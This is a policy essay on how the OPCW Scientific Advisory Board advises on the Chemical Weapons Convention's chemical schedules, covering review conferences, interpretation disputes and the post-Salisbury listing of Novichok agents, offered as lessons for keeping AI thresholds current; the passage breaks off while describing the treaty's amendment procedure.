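# The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board, the chemical weapons schedules, and lessons for updating AI thresholds

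## The chemical schedules and the board that advises on them

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the treaty by which nearly all countries have given up chemical weapons. It entered into force on 29 April 1997, and Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (2022), counted 193 members out of a possible 197. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the treaty. Its inspectors verify the destruction of stockpiles and visit chemical plants to check that no new weapons are being made. The treaty's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, known as the schedules, which largely determine what member states have to report, which plants the inspectors visit and what trade the treaty restricts.

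The list of chemicals that diplomats finished in 1992 becomes outdated as chemists make new molecules. The negotiators foresaw this and provided for a Scientific Advisory Board, now 25 experts, to advise the OPCW on changes in science. The board's experience is of some interest to the governments and AI companies that have begun to write AI thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or training compute at which extra duties or safeguards apply to an AI system. They soon have to ask how to keep those thresholds current.

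### A ban defined by purpose

Under Article II of the Convention, every toxic chemical, whether or not the Convention lists it, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. Munitions and devices designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals are also chemical weapons, as is equipment designed specifically for use with them.

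The definition of a toxic chemical is just as wide. It covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes, regardless of its origin or method of production. This includes plant poisons and toxic molecules that nobody has yet made. The same rule extends to precursors, the reactants used to make toxic chemicals.

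The four lawful purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control. The condition about types and quantities gives other governments something to check besides the holder's stated purpose. For example, a laboratory that develops antidotes can justify a small sample of nerve agent but would struggle to justify a tonne.

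Chlorine is the usual test case for what counts as a chemical weapon. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, discusses this question, which had come up during the OPCW's investigation of the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma. Industry makes, trades and consumes more than 55 million tonnes of chlorine a year, and the chemical is on none of the three schedules. A cylinder of chlorine on its way to a factory is not a chemical weapon, but the chlorine becomes one if someone releases it to hurt people, even though it is unscheduled.

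### What the three schedules add

The *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They are lists for verification, and the Annex gives guidelines for each. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, or that carry a high risk of such use, and that have little or no peaceful use. It includes sulfur mustard, the nerve agents, and the biotoxins (poisons made by living organisms) ricin and saxitoxin. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and precursors that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that have been or might be used as weapons, or that are important in making other listed chemicals, but that industry may produce on a large scale.

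The guidelines contain no numbers. A chemical belongs in Schedule 1 if its toxicity and other properties "would enable" its use as a weapon, in Schedule 2 if they "could", and in Schedule 3 if they "might". The criteria are factors to take into account rather than pass-or-fail tests. Two competent chemists could therefore place the same compound in different schedules based on the same data, and the treaty leaves the final judgment to governments.

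Once a chemical is on a schedule, member states have duties covering declarations, inspections and trade. They collect information from their firms and declare it to the OPCW. In the United Kingdom, the energy department DESNZ does this as the National Authority under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, sending in detailed declarations on plant sites every year. OPCW teams then visit declared facilities to confirm that the declarations are complete and accurate. The OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these visits as cooperative rather than investigative. Member states may transfer Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals only to one another. They may send a Schedule 3 chemical to a country outside the treaty if the recipient supplies an end-use certificate and promises not to pass the chemical on. For Schedule 1 chemicals, states must also limit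 production to small volumes under strict OPCW supervision.

Some rules also cover chemicals that appear on no schedule. Firms must report certain unlisted organic chemicals once production passes set quantities, with additional requirements for those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Any member that suspects a breach can request a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and that member may not refuse. Each member must also adopt the "necessary measures" at home to restrict toxic chemicals, listed or not, to lawful uses, and must make prohibited conduct a crime.

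The adequacy of the schedules mainly affects whether declarations bring the right plants to inspectors' attention and whether shipments of worrying chemicals leave a record. It seldom affects whether a weapon is legal. Routine inspectors check what states have declared, so they have nothing to check if a chemical is on no list and in no reporting category.

Detection, the third practical matter, is less closely tied to the lists. The OPCW relies on designated laboratories, and in November 2024 it had 30 for environmental samples and 18 for biomedical ones, according to its *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025). Chemists identify a substance in a sample by comparing their measurements with reference data, and the OPCW can collect such data on unlisted chemicals too, as the Board has urged. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments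 in Science and Technology* (2023) recommended that the Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, keep adding data on riot control agents and on CNS-acting chemicals (those that act on the central nervous system) to its analytical database. It also reported significant gaps in what was known about the four entries added to Schedule 1 in 2020, so listing had not by itself given laboratories the knowledge they need.

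Listing a chemical has some legal effects. Article II defines a riot control agent as a chemical that is *not* on any schedule, so a listed compound cannot be one. Listing can also change the status of a plant. Leaving aside exceptions for small capacity and permitted output, a plant designed to make a Schedule 1 chemical counts as a chemical weapons production facility, while a plant for any other chemical counts only if that chemical has no permitted use above one tonne a year and could serve as a weapon. The lists also carry political weight. The Trench noted in 2018 that Russia tended to stress the schedules over the general purpose criterion, and that this informed its position on chlorine. A government can more easily cast doubt on an accusation when the chemical is on no list. This is a reason to keep the lists up to date, though a weaker one than the practical arguments, because chlorine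 itself could hardly go on a schedule. No inspection system could track 55 million tonnes of it a year.

### How a scientific board came into the treaty

France first proposed a scientific council in 1987, in the Conference on Disarmament committee that was drafting the Convention. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* traces the proposal's history. France argued that new science could undermine the verification system the drafters were building. The proposal was so vague that nobody objected. Two years later, when the treaty was much further along, France added that science transcends national interests and could therefore provide an objective assessment.

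Scientists from universities, industry and research establishments were meanwhile joining many delegations, which helped persuade negotiators that the future organisation would also need scientific advice. When drafting the wording, the negotiators disagreed over whether the organisation's Director-General or the member states would control the advisory board. They settled the matter temporarily by keeping the wording vague, which The Trench, following a doctoral thesis on the subject, calls "constructive ambiguity".

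Article VIII, paragraph 21(h) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, to review scientific developments that could affect the treaty and to direct the Director-General to set up a Scientific Advisory Board. The Board exists so that the Director-General can give specialised advice to the Conference, the Executive Council or individual states. Under paragraph 45, the Director-General organises the Board and appoints its members in consultation with member states.

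This looseness later led to a dispute. A Preparatory Commission of signatory states worked from January 1993 to April 1997 but failed to agree on the Board's terms of reference. The treaty's entry into force ended the deadlock, because the Board was now an obligation and the Conference had set a deadline. At its first session, in May 1997, the Conference assigned unresolved issues to facilitators, who were to consult governments and return with a draft. Some influential states, including Russia and Iran, had not ratified in time to attend that session. The Conference adopted the terms of reference on 5 December 1997, and the Board first met in September 1998.

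A comparison with biological weapons suggests how much the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention mattered. In the 1990s, negotiators working on a protocol to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention postponed a decision on a scientific board, and the talks collapsed in 2001. In The Trench's reading, they had never agreed that such advice was necessary. The Chemical Weapons Convention already contained that agreement, and governments were left to argue about the details, which they could not put off forever.

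The states gave the Board little money. In the Board's founding decision, which the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004) reproduces with later amendments, the Conference agreed to pay travel and daily expenses for one meeting a year and ruled that any other meeting should cost the organisation nothing. The Board has since relied on donors for extra work. The European Union funded two workshops that contributed to the Board's 2023 report, and in 2025 the Board's chair thanked Mexico and the Philippines for donating to its trust fund.

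### Who sits on the Board, and who can ask it questions

Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the Board has 25 members, whom the Director-General chooses from member states' nominees after consulting those states. He should look for eminent scientists from universities, research institutes, chemical companies and defence establishments, with preference for those who already know how the Convention works. Members must be citizens of member states. They serve three-year terms, with no more than two in a row. Four new members joined in January 2025, and seven, more than a quarter of the Board, were due to leave at the end of that year. The members elect their chair and vice-chair each year.

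The Board does much of its work without being asked. Its first function is to assess scientific developments relevant to the Convention and report them. The chair drafts the agenda of each meeting in consultation with the Director-General, who can add any item within the Board's remit. The Director-General can also call extra meetings, either on his own initiative or at the request of the Executive Council or the Conference. The Secretariat may request technical advice, such as whether a verification method is sound. The Conference may also direct the Board to advise on relevant science before each Review Conference, a special session held about every five years to examine how the treaty is working.

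An individual government may nominate experts and propose changes to the schedules, on which the Board can then advise. But the rules give it no right to convene the Board or add items to its agenda, and formal correspondence between Board members and governments has to go through the Secretariat. A government that wants the Board to consider a question therefore has to persuade the Director-General or find allies on the Council. Past requests from the Director-General have covered medical treatment for people exposed to chemical agents, the storage and stability of samples, riot control agents and, in 2018, new types of nerve agent.

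The Board can only advise. It cannot add chemicals to the schedules or remove them, bind a state, or instruct the Secretariat. Under its terms of reference, it advises "as necessary" on changes that states have already proposed under Article XV, the Convention's amendment article. It may report concerns about a class of chemicals, but the lists stay as they are unless a government proposes a change. The Board's own requests are correspondingly modest. In April 2025 it recommended workshops to inform states' discussions about adapting the Annex with scientific evidence, and it asked for more staff with expertise in emerging technologies.

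### From the Board's report to a decision

The Board sends its reports to the Director-General, who submits them to the Executive Council together with his own response (Tang, 2018, *Overview of the SAB's Report to the 4th Review Conference*, written while Tang was the Board's vice-chair). The Council then passes the advice to the Conference. The Board adopts its reports by consensus. If members cannot agree on a conclusion, the report reflects the minority view as well.

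The Director-General heads the Secretariat and the inspectors. The Conference appoints him on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once, and *Article VIII* forbids him to take instructions from any government. The Board advises the Director-General, and he advises the political organs. Kathleen Lawand, a legal officer at the OPCW in its first year, argued in the Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) that this arrangement underscores the Board's independence. The scientists never have to negotiate the text of their report with delegations.

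The drawback is that much depends on the Director-General. He needs the confidence of the governments that appointed him, and he decides which recommendations to pursue and how strongly to endorse them. He cannot rewrite the Board's advice, however, because the Council receives the Board's report alongside his response. When he agrees with the Board, he can act quickly. In 2024 the Board recommended a working group on artificial intelligence; he set one up, and it began work on 1 January 2025.

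The Conference elects the Executive Council's 41 members for two-year terms. Article VIII distributes the seats by region: ten to Western European and other states, nine each to Africa and Asia, seven to Latin America and the Caribbean, five to Eastern Europe, and one that alternates between Asia and Latin America and the Caribbean. As a rule, sixteen of the seats should go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries in their regions. The Council supervises the Secretariat and prepares the Conference's business. Its decisions on matters of substance require two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes.

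Every member state has one vote in the Conference, which decides matters of substance by consensus where it can. If consensus fails, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps working towards consensus. After that, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide the matter. Proposals have usually been through bilateral talks, the regional groups and the Council before they reach the Conference, and a scientific recommendation can gain support or stall at any of these stages.

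The Director-General can create a temporary working group when a subject needs more depth than a general survey allows. He sets the group's question and deadline, and a Board member chairs it. Such groups often run for two years, according to Hotchkiss and Clapham, two OPCW scientists, but the one on artificial intelligence was given one year because the field was moving so fast. By 2023 the Board had completed groups on the convergence of chemistry and biology, on education, on verification and on investigative science, and a group on biotoxins was at work. The Board reviews each group's report and sends its comments to the Director-General. The rules also require it to attach the group's report, "without modification", to its own annual report, so a majority on the Board can disagree with the specialists but cannot rewrite their report.

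Under paragraph 22 of *Article VIII*, member states must also take relevant scientific and technological developments into account when they review the treaty at a Review Conference. The Board has written a report for each of the five conferences so far, from 2003 to 2023. These conferences are the only scheduled occasions when every member government must consider the science, whether or not anyone has a proposal to make.

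### Independence and geographical balance

The OPCW's rules seek both the best available experts and a membership in which the governments concerned feel represented, though these aims can conflict. Members serve in their individual capacity, which the FCDO says "separates the science from the politics". They must disclose anything that could affect their impartiality and report each year who paid for them to attend extra meetings and working groups. They deliberate in closed session, and the Director-General may dismiss a member for just cause, such as a breach of confidentiality. But governments draw up the list of candidates, and the rules require "a fair distribution of appointments from the regions".

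Independence matters because a member who spoke for a government would bring that government's position on riot control agents or nerve agents into the Board's discussions, and the Board would become a smaller and less accountable Executive Council. Its reports would then reflect what states were prepared to accept, which the Director-General can find out in other ways.

The case for regional balance is that the governments that receive the Board's advice also vote on it, and they could easily dismiss a report from scientists of five or six rich countries as those countries' view. Chemical industries also differ between regions, as do the laboratories and hospitals that would have to respond to an attack. There is some evidence that members' national ties matter in practice. *Truth, science and chemical weapons* (Smallwood, 2023), a doctoral thesis that the University of Sussex first posted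 in 2010, drew on interviews and an extended placement inside the OPCW. It found that countries' ways of handling expert advice at home reappear in their relations with international expert advisers, and that states often politicize science in this setting, using it to speed policy up, slow it down or change the subject. Board members formally serve in an individual capacity, but that does not remove this pressure, which may reach the Board through the choice of nominees or the reception of its reports.

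The Director-General has to cover every relevant field of chemistry and every region with 25 seats, choosing from a list he did not write. The OPCW infographic *The Scientific Advisory Board* shows that the 2015 members came from 25 different countries. Even with only one seat per country, at least 168 of the 193 member states have nobody on the Board at any given time.

The rules for working groups are less restrictive. The Director-General can appoint people the Board suggests as well as those governments nominate, so a specialist without a government nomination can still take part if he or she is a citizen of a member state. The regional rule does not apply to these groups either. This seems sensible, because the standing Board has to be acceptable to 193 governments, while members of a group that meets for a year or two on one technical question can be chosen mainly for their knowledge.

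## Surveying scientific change before each review conference

Before each Review Conference, the Board writes a report that gives all member states the same account of the science. This is its largest recurring task, and the steps have been much the same each time. The Board collects evidence over the five years between conferences, drafts recommendations in the final months and gives the text to the Director-General, who publishes it with a written response. The Board's chair then presents the findings to the delegations.

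### Collecting the evidence

The report for the Fifth Review Conference, which the OPCW published in February 2023, illustrates the procedure. The Board started from its four earlier reports and the discussions at its nine regular sessions since the previous conference. It added the findings of its temporary working groups and two workshops, along with its answer to a question from the Director-General about new types of nerve agent. Members also drew on scientific papers, patents, outside meetings such as the CONVERGENCE workshops in Spiez, Switzerland, and their own expertise.

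The Board counted 21 meetings and workshops in this work, with a combined 546 participants from 50 member states. The participants produced 19 reports and received 227 presentations and briefings. The nine sessions, the two workshops and six meetings of the group on biotoxins make up 17 of the 21 meetings, and the group on investigative science presumably held the other four.

The figure of 546 probably counts some people several times. For the 2018 conference, the OPCW reported a combined participation of 747 by 289 individuals from 58 states. If people returned as often in the later period, the 546 represents a little over 200 individuals. The other totals also fell, mainly because of the pandemic. The Board counted 27 meetings and 453 presentations for the 2018 report, and heard half as many presentations for the 2023 one. In the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory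 Board* (2023), the Director-General acknowledged that the Board had been unable to meet in person for three years and had had less time to consider developments. The counts are a fair measure of the Board's effort and breadth, but not of whether it noticed the right things.

The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Seventh Session* (2018) shows what a regular session involves. Over five days that March, members heard about 20 emerging issues in biological engineering, the use of biosensors to detect toxic chemicals, and an artificial intelligence project called "If Plants Could Talk". Secretariat staff briefed them on declarations, industry inspections and old chemical weapons. The Deputy Director-General warned against focusing the review too narrowly on interesting but unproven technology. By the end of the week, the Board had completed its recommendations for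 that year's Review Conference. Four members were attending their first session, so they helped to finalise advice based largely on evidence from before they joined. Some turnover is unavoidable because a member's term lasts three years and the survey takes five.

The Board hears from a wider range of people through workshops with outside partners. Its main partner in the early years was the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the body that sets standards for naming chemicals. IUPAC held a workshop in Bergen, Norway, in 2002. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2002), the Board then studied the speakers' abstracts and a near-final draft of IUPAC's report before endorsing a set of observations. One was that new methods may have greatly shortened the early stages of developing a toxic agent but had not affected the later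 stages, in which a developer turns a compound into an effective weapon.

IUPAC and the OPCW jointly organised the next workshop in Zagreb in April 2007, a year before the Second Review Conference. *Impact of Scientific Developments on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Balali-Mood, Steyn and colleagues, 2008) presents its findings and recommendations for governments to use in their review. A third workshop followed in Spiez in February 2012. Since then the Board has organised workshops with other partners and European Union funding. It held four in 2016 and 2017, on chemical forensics, medical countermeasures, emerging technologies and trends in chemical production, and two in June 2022, on AI-assisted chemistry and developments in the chemical industry.

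The survey relies on open sources. The Board explained in 2002 that, as an international advisory body, it has no access to intelligence or classified information about new agents, except confidential material it receives through the OPCW. The Board is therefore least likely to find a government's secret weapons programme. In 2012 it had too little peer-reviewed information even to assess the reported Novichok nerve agents.

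The Board removed all references to scientific literature and open-source information from the public version of its 2023 report, saying this was for clarity. It added that member states might obtain a fully referenced version on request. Chemists at universities and companies therefore cannot trace the Board's conclusions to the papers behind them, which matters because the Board's only authority comes from the quality of its evidence.

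The 2023 report contains 45 recommendations under seven themes ranging from advice on chemicals to scientific literacy. Most cite the part of the technical annex that supports them. The Board addressed only two directly to member states. In one it asked for data on the chemicals added to Schedule 1 in 2020, and in the other for data on CNS-acting chemicals. It addressed nearly all the others to the Secretariat, the Director-General, the OPCW Laboratory or itself, with tasks such as testing a new analytical method or organising a workshop.

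### The Director-General's response

In 2003 and 2008 the Director-General sent governments the Board's report and his own assessment in a single document. Since the third conference he has issued his response separately. He also responds to the reports of the Board's regular sessions, so governments receive his views on its advice between conferences too.

The 2023 OPCW response addresses the recommendations theme by theme, and its wording gives some indication of how far the Director-General meant to act on them. He agreed that the OPCW's analytical database should be as comprehensive as possible and urged states to share what they knew about the newly scheduled chemicals. He agreed only that dried blood spots, which keep medical samples usable for longer, deserved further attention. He went beyond the Board's recommendations on industrial chemistry, calling changes in production technologies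 one of the Secretariat's key priorities and saying he wanted an in-depth examination of their effect on verification.

The Board had also suggested two new temporary working groups, one on CNS-acting chemicals and one on chemical profiling, which means finding out from a sample how and where someone made a chemical. When he discussed these subjects, the Director-General accepted the Board's concerns but did not mention a new group. Since he decides whether to create such groups, a proposal for one can lapse without anyone formally rejecting it.

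The Director-General's response can also show governments where on their agenda to raise the Board's advice. In 2008 the Board advised governments to make sure that national laws and industry practice reflected the full breadth of the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon. In the note that the OPCW circulated with the report, the Director-General agreed and pointed out where on the conference's agenda delegations could raise this. He added his own concern that work on delivering incapacitating chemicals for law enforcement might be hard to distinguish from a weapons programme.

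Governments have had different amounts of time to read the reports. The final report for the First Review Conference is dated five days before the scheduled opening, although an interim text was ready the previous November. The Board expected governments to comment on that text before it wrote the final version, so they could see it early but also press for changes. The 2008 report preceded its conference by less than six weeks, the 2012 report by more than five months, the 2018 report by almost seven months and the 2023 report by just under twelve weeks.

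The later dates are a problem because governments do most of their preparation before the conference. A working group open to any member state worked for about a year before the 2023 conference, according to CBW Events' *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023), daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie. The Board's report did not come out until February, when most of that year had passed, and the group's chair circulated a draft outcome text in April.

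### What the five reports said about the schedules

The Board's advice on the schedules changed considerably between 2008 and 2018, as the table shows. The final column covers the Review Conference that received each report.

| Report | Advice on the schedules | Fields the Board flagged | What member states did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, 2003 (interim text, November 2002) | "No compelling need" to amend them yet, though a need might arise | Rapid synthesis and screening; genomics; production using enzymes and cells | Affirmed the breadth of the treaty's definition; changed no schedule |
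| OPCW, 2008 | Advised against adding chemicals | Convergence; faster discovery of chemicals; nanotechnology; delivery; production technologies | Agreed a final document; changed no schedule |
| OPCW, 2012 | Found ricin and saxitoxin correctly placed in Schedule 1; did not recommend a review | The same five fields | Agreed a final document in 2013; changed no schedule |
| OPCW, 2018 | Recommended considering a review of all three schedules | Genome editing and gene synthesis; AI and large data sets; remote sensing; unmanned systems | Agreed no final document; the chairperson's report "noted" the Board's report |
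| OPCW, 2023 | Asked for data on the 2020 additions; did not repeat the call for a review | AI; 3D printing; biotechnology | Agreed no final document; the factual report recorded the Board chair's briefing |

In 2008 the Board expected the number of toxic compounds with weapons potential to keep rising, but it preferred to rely on the general purpose criterion because every addition to the schedules would create more reporting and verification work. The Director-General agreed. In remarks that the OPCW circulated before the 2013 conference, the Board's chair, Stefan Mogl, acknowledged that some observers had proposed a review of the schedules, but the Board had not recommended one.

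By 2018 the Board thought that chemistry and the chemical industry had changed enough in a quarter of a century to justify reviewing the schedules. It suggested that a review should ask whether each listed chemical was in the right schedule and whether any chemicals should be added or removed. It also questioned whether anyone could accurately monitor Schedule 3 chemicals that industry makes in very large quantities, such as more than 100,000 tonnes a year. In 2008 the Board had worried that longer lists would overload the verification system, but a review that also removed chemicals could ease that worry.

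The 2008 and 2012 reports cover the same five fields, which lets the Board check earlier expectations. Some observers had thought that microreactors, very small devices for continuous chemical production, might become a critical problem for the treaty. Mogl reported in 2013 that they had become more common in research laboratories but were not yet in wide industrial use. The Board was similarly calm about drug companies' growing databases of new compounds. Most of the data came from tests on cells or in glassware, which are less informative about human toxicity than the animal tests in the weapons programmes of the 1950s to 1970s.

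Other technologies changed quickly. When the Fourth Review Conference met, 3D printing was mainly used to make prototypes, but by 2023 many industries used it in production. A survey every five years can detect a change of that size, but only after it has happened. The board has to rely on its regular sessions and working groups to detect faster changes.

### Two conferences without an agreed document

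The Fourth Review Conference, in November 2018, ended without consensus. Its chairperson, Agustín Vásquez Gómez of El Salvador, issued a summary on his own authority, the *Chairperson's Report of the Proceedings of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). He explained that delegations had worked on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. He stressed that the Board should continue its advisory role and "noted" the Board's report and the Director-General's response. This wording would have committed delegations to very little even if they had all accepted it.

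The Fifth Review Conference, in May 2023, also failed. Rozei (2023), in *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus*, reported that Russia and Syria blocked the draft because they objected to any mention of Syria's use of chemical weapons. The OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Special Session of the Conference* (2023) is purely factual and mentions the Board's report only to record that the Board's chair, Günther Povoden, had briefed the delegations. Some people blamed the conference's five-day length, but a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, 2023) argued that the outcome did not depend on it.

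The dispute in 2023 was about Syria, not science. CBW Events reported progress on several other subjects, including industry verification, before the talks collapsed on the fourth day. But the all-or-nothing approach meant that the disagreement over Syria prevented agreement on everything else. The rules allowed a vote, and some governments were interested in one, but Review Conferences have always decided matters of substance by consensus.

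When a review conference failed to agree on a document, the effect on the Board's recommendations depended on who had to carry them out. In 2023 most of them were for the Secretariat or the Director-General, who had already published his response and could act without a conference document. The Board also campaigned for the OPCW to analyse biomedical samples, such as blood and urine from victims. Progress took two decades and continued after the conferences stopped agreeing on documents. The Board proposed a working group in 2002. In 2008 the OPCW still could not analyse such samples but was planning a first exercise for laboratories. It had run three by 2013, and by late 2024 it had a network of designated laboratories for this work.

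The 2018 proposal to consider a review of the schedules was less successful. It needed governments to act, but the conference produced no agreed text in which they could take it up. States added four entries to Schedule 1 in 2020, but through specific proposals rather than a general review. In April 2025 the Board was still recommending workshops.

Agreement at earlier conferences had not guaranteed action either. In 2013 delegations held their longest debate on incapacitating chemicals since the treaty entered into force, but they put no specific language on the subject in the final document, as CBW Events noted at the time. An agreed document is useful mainly because later meetings can build on it. The 2018 and 2023 conferences, for example, cited recommendations from 2013 as a basis for inviting representatives of the chemical industry and the scientific community.

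Guthrie, who wrote the daily reports, took a fairly positive view of the 2023 failure. He argued that the working group's year of discussion was in many ways the true review, and that the annual Conference could later adopt the points on which delegations had nearly agreed. This is plausible for matters such as industry verification, where governments were already negotiating a text, but less so for the Board's recommendations, few of which had reached a draft decision.

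### Interpreting the entries already on the lists

Some of the Board's advice concerns what existing schedule entries mean. Governments can follow this advice without amending the treaty, by changing how firms fill in their declarations.

Salts are the longest-running example. Some scheduled chemicals can also exist as salts, which have different physical properties and which companies often prefer because they are easier to handle. A chemist can usually convert a salt back to the original chemical with little effort. The Board concluded in the late 1990s that the treaty should treat a chemical and its salts alike. A group of government experts disagreed, and in practice states do not regard a salt as covered unless a schedule names it. In 2002 the Board noted that some firms making salts might have to file declarations anyway, because the listed chemical exists for a time during production.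 The Director-General drew states' attention to this advice in 2008, and the Board restated its original view in 2012.

Registry numbers cause a similar difficulty. The Chemical Abstracts Service assigns these numbers to chemical substances, and the treaty's drafters printed them beside entries in the schedules to help identify the chemicals. Some governments appeared to treat the numbers as legally decisive. The Board has advised against this since 2002, because the service sometimes changes a number and may give different numbers to different forms of one compound. For example, the number for saxitoxin in Schedule 1 belongs to a different form of the toxin from the one that a weapons programme had used.

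The Board's advice on this point had some practical effect. In 2008 the Director-General agreed that the OPCW's handbook for declarations should list the registry numbers for each entry, which the Secretariat had already worked with the European chemical industry's association to identify. In 2018 several Board members welcomed plans to let users of the declaration software search by chemical structure, since some declared chemicals have no registry number.

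In April 2016 the Board answered a request from the Director-General about isotopic labels and stereochemistry. An isotopically labelled chemical contains a particular isotope, often a rare one, in place of the usual atom, which lets laboratories trace or measure a substance. Stereoisomers have the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. In its 2018 report the Board recommended that all labelled forms and stereoisomers of a scheduled chemical belong to the same schedule as that chemical, whatever their registry numbers. Without such a rule, two firms handling forms of the same agent could reach different conclusions about whether to declare them.

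The Board has also advised on traces and very small quantities. In 2012 it found that some Schedule 1 chemicals could form as impurities in industrial processes. It saw no threat to the treaty while concentrations remained low, because isolating the chemicals would be impractical. But it warned that regulators might have to take the impurities into account, and it asked states to find out whether they formed in their own industries. In 2010 the Board had suggested relaxing a rule on transfers of toxins. States may send up to five milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes without the usual 30 days' notice, and the Board wanted to extend this exemption to ricin and to laboratory analysis. This would make it easier for laboratories to obtain reference samples.

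The definition of ricin was also unclear, because the castor plant makes several variants of the toxin. In 1999 the Board proposed counting every variant as ricin as long as the molecule remained intact. The Conference endorsed the Board's findings on ricin in 2000 but left out the proposed definition. The Board resubmitted the definition two years later and suggested that the declarations handbook could include it.

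The Board has sometimes had to correct its own advice. In 2008 it reported that "captive use", in which a factory makes a Schedule 1 chemical and consumes it within the same process, had no practical relevance. The Director-General concluded that nobody should pursue the matter further. By 2012 the Board considered captive use technically feasible and asked states to assess its scale. Mogl told the 2013 conference that, according to literature studies, it was more common than people had thought. Errors like this are a reason to revisit old questions at each review, even those that an earlier report appears to have settled.

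### Preparing for 2028

If the usual five-year interval holds, the Sixth Review Conference will take place in 2028. Each of the Board's surveys draws on the sessions held since the previous conference, so as of October 2026 the survey for 2028 should be well past its halfway point. It should also include the results of the groups on biotoxins and artificial intelligence. If governments keep to the timetable they used for 2023, their preparatory working group will start in 2027. The Board could help by finishing its report earlier than it did for 2023, so that the group can use it from the start.

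The 2028 review conference may not reach agreement. After the 2023 conference, CBW Events saw little chance of consensus on strategic documents until states resolved their disputes over the use of chemical weapons. The Syrian government at the centre of one dispute fell in December 2024, but the disagreements with Russia over the nerve agent attacks in Britain and on Alexei Navalny remain. If the 2028 conference also ends without agreement, the recommendations most likely to be implemented will again be those the Director-General can carry out himself.

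## Deciding whether to list a new agent: the Novichok case

Governments made their first change to the schedules in November 2019, more than 22 years after the Convention entered into force. They added the Novichok nerve agents and certain carbamates, another group of toxic chemicals. Reports of the Novichok agents had been public since the early 1990s, but no government proposed listing them until attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. This is the only case so far in which new agents first known through rumour have been added to the schedules.

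### Claims the Board could not check

"Novichok" is Russian for "newcomer". The name became known abroad through Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had headed the department for countering foreign technical intelligence at a Russian state institute for organic chemistry. In the early 1990s he alleged that Soviet scientists had secretly developed a new generation of nerve agents. He wrote about Russia's chemical weapons again in a 1994 report for the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, and in a 2008 memoir. Negotiators finished the schedules in 1992, at about the time his claims became public, and did not list the agents.

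The Board reviewed the reported Novichok agents in 2011. In a report the OPCW published in October 2012, the Board still called them an "allegedly new class" and said it lacked the peer-reviewed information to assess them. It did not treat the matter as urgent, partly because the general purpose criterion already covered every possible agent.

The same report described a practical problem that the general purpose criterion could not solve. Inspection teams could test for toxic chemicals outside the Annex on Chemicals only by sending samples to a designated laboratory, and no designated laboratory had yet done such an analysis for the OPCW. The Board called this a weakness in detecting the re-emergence of chemical weapons.

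Peer-reviewed evidence is a sensible minimum for most of the Board's work, but not for assessing secret weapons. Military scientists who develop a new agent do not publish their results, so the Board could have waited indefinitely for better papers. Governments, unlike the Board, have access to intelligence, and any member state could have proposed listing the agents at any time after 1997.

### The request after Salisbury

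On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. At Britain's request, an OPCW team visited later that month, and on 12 April the OPCW confirmed the identity of the chemical, which was not on any schedule. On 30 June the same agent poisoned two more people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them died.

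After the first visit, Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü asked the Board for advice on chemicals that were, or might be, new types of nerve agent. *Briefing to States Parties* (Tang and Curty, 2019) dates his request to 30 April 2018. He wanted the Board to brief delegations before the Executive Council met in mid-July. On 2 May he also asked member states for information. Twelve Board members volunteered to work on the question by correspondence, and the Board delivered its advice on 3 July, 64 days after the request.

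The OPCW's public list of the Board's documents omits this advice, although it includes two other working papers prepared for the same session. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) contains a public summary. The Director-General had told the Board to start from the chemicals it had reviewed in 2011 and their close relatives. Members searched publicly available accounts, scientific papers and patents, and identified a set of relevant chemical families, for which they found no established peaceful use. For some of the chemicals, nobody had published any experimental data, and there was almost no information on toxicity.

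Most of the Board's recommendations were about preparing the OPCW to deal with the agents. The Board asked the Secretariat to ensure it could detect the chemicals in the field, protect its inspectors, treat anyone exposed, and handle samples safely. The Secretariat would also need reference standards (authenticated samples laboratories use for comparison) and data on the agents' precursors and breakdown products. The Board had found none of the information needed for this work in the open literature, so it urged governments to share what they had with the Secretariat in a way that minimized the risk of proliferation.

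The Board recommended considering whether to change the schedules to address the new agents and their precursors. The wording was cautious, but it went further than the 2012 report. The OPCW now had samples of an agent that someone had used, with laboratory results confirming what it was, though the published literature had not improved much since then.

### The procedure for changing the schedules

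Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a difficult procedure for ordinary amendments and an easier one for technical changes to the treaty's annexes. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference, which takes place only if at least a third of member states support considering the proposal. A majority of all members must then vote in favour, with none against, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the change.

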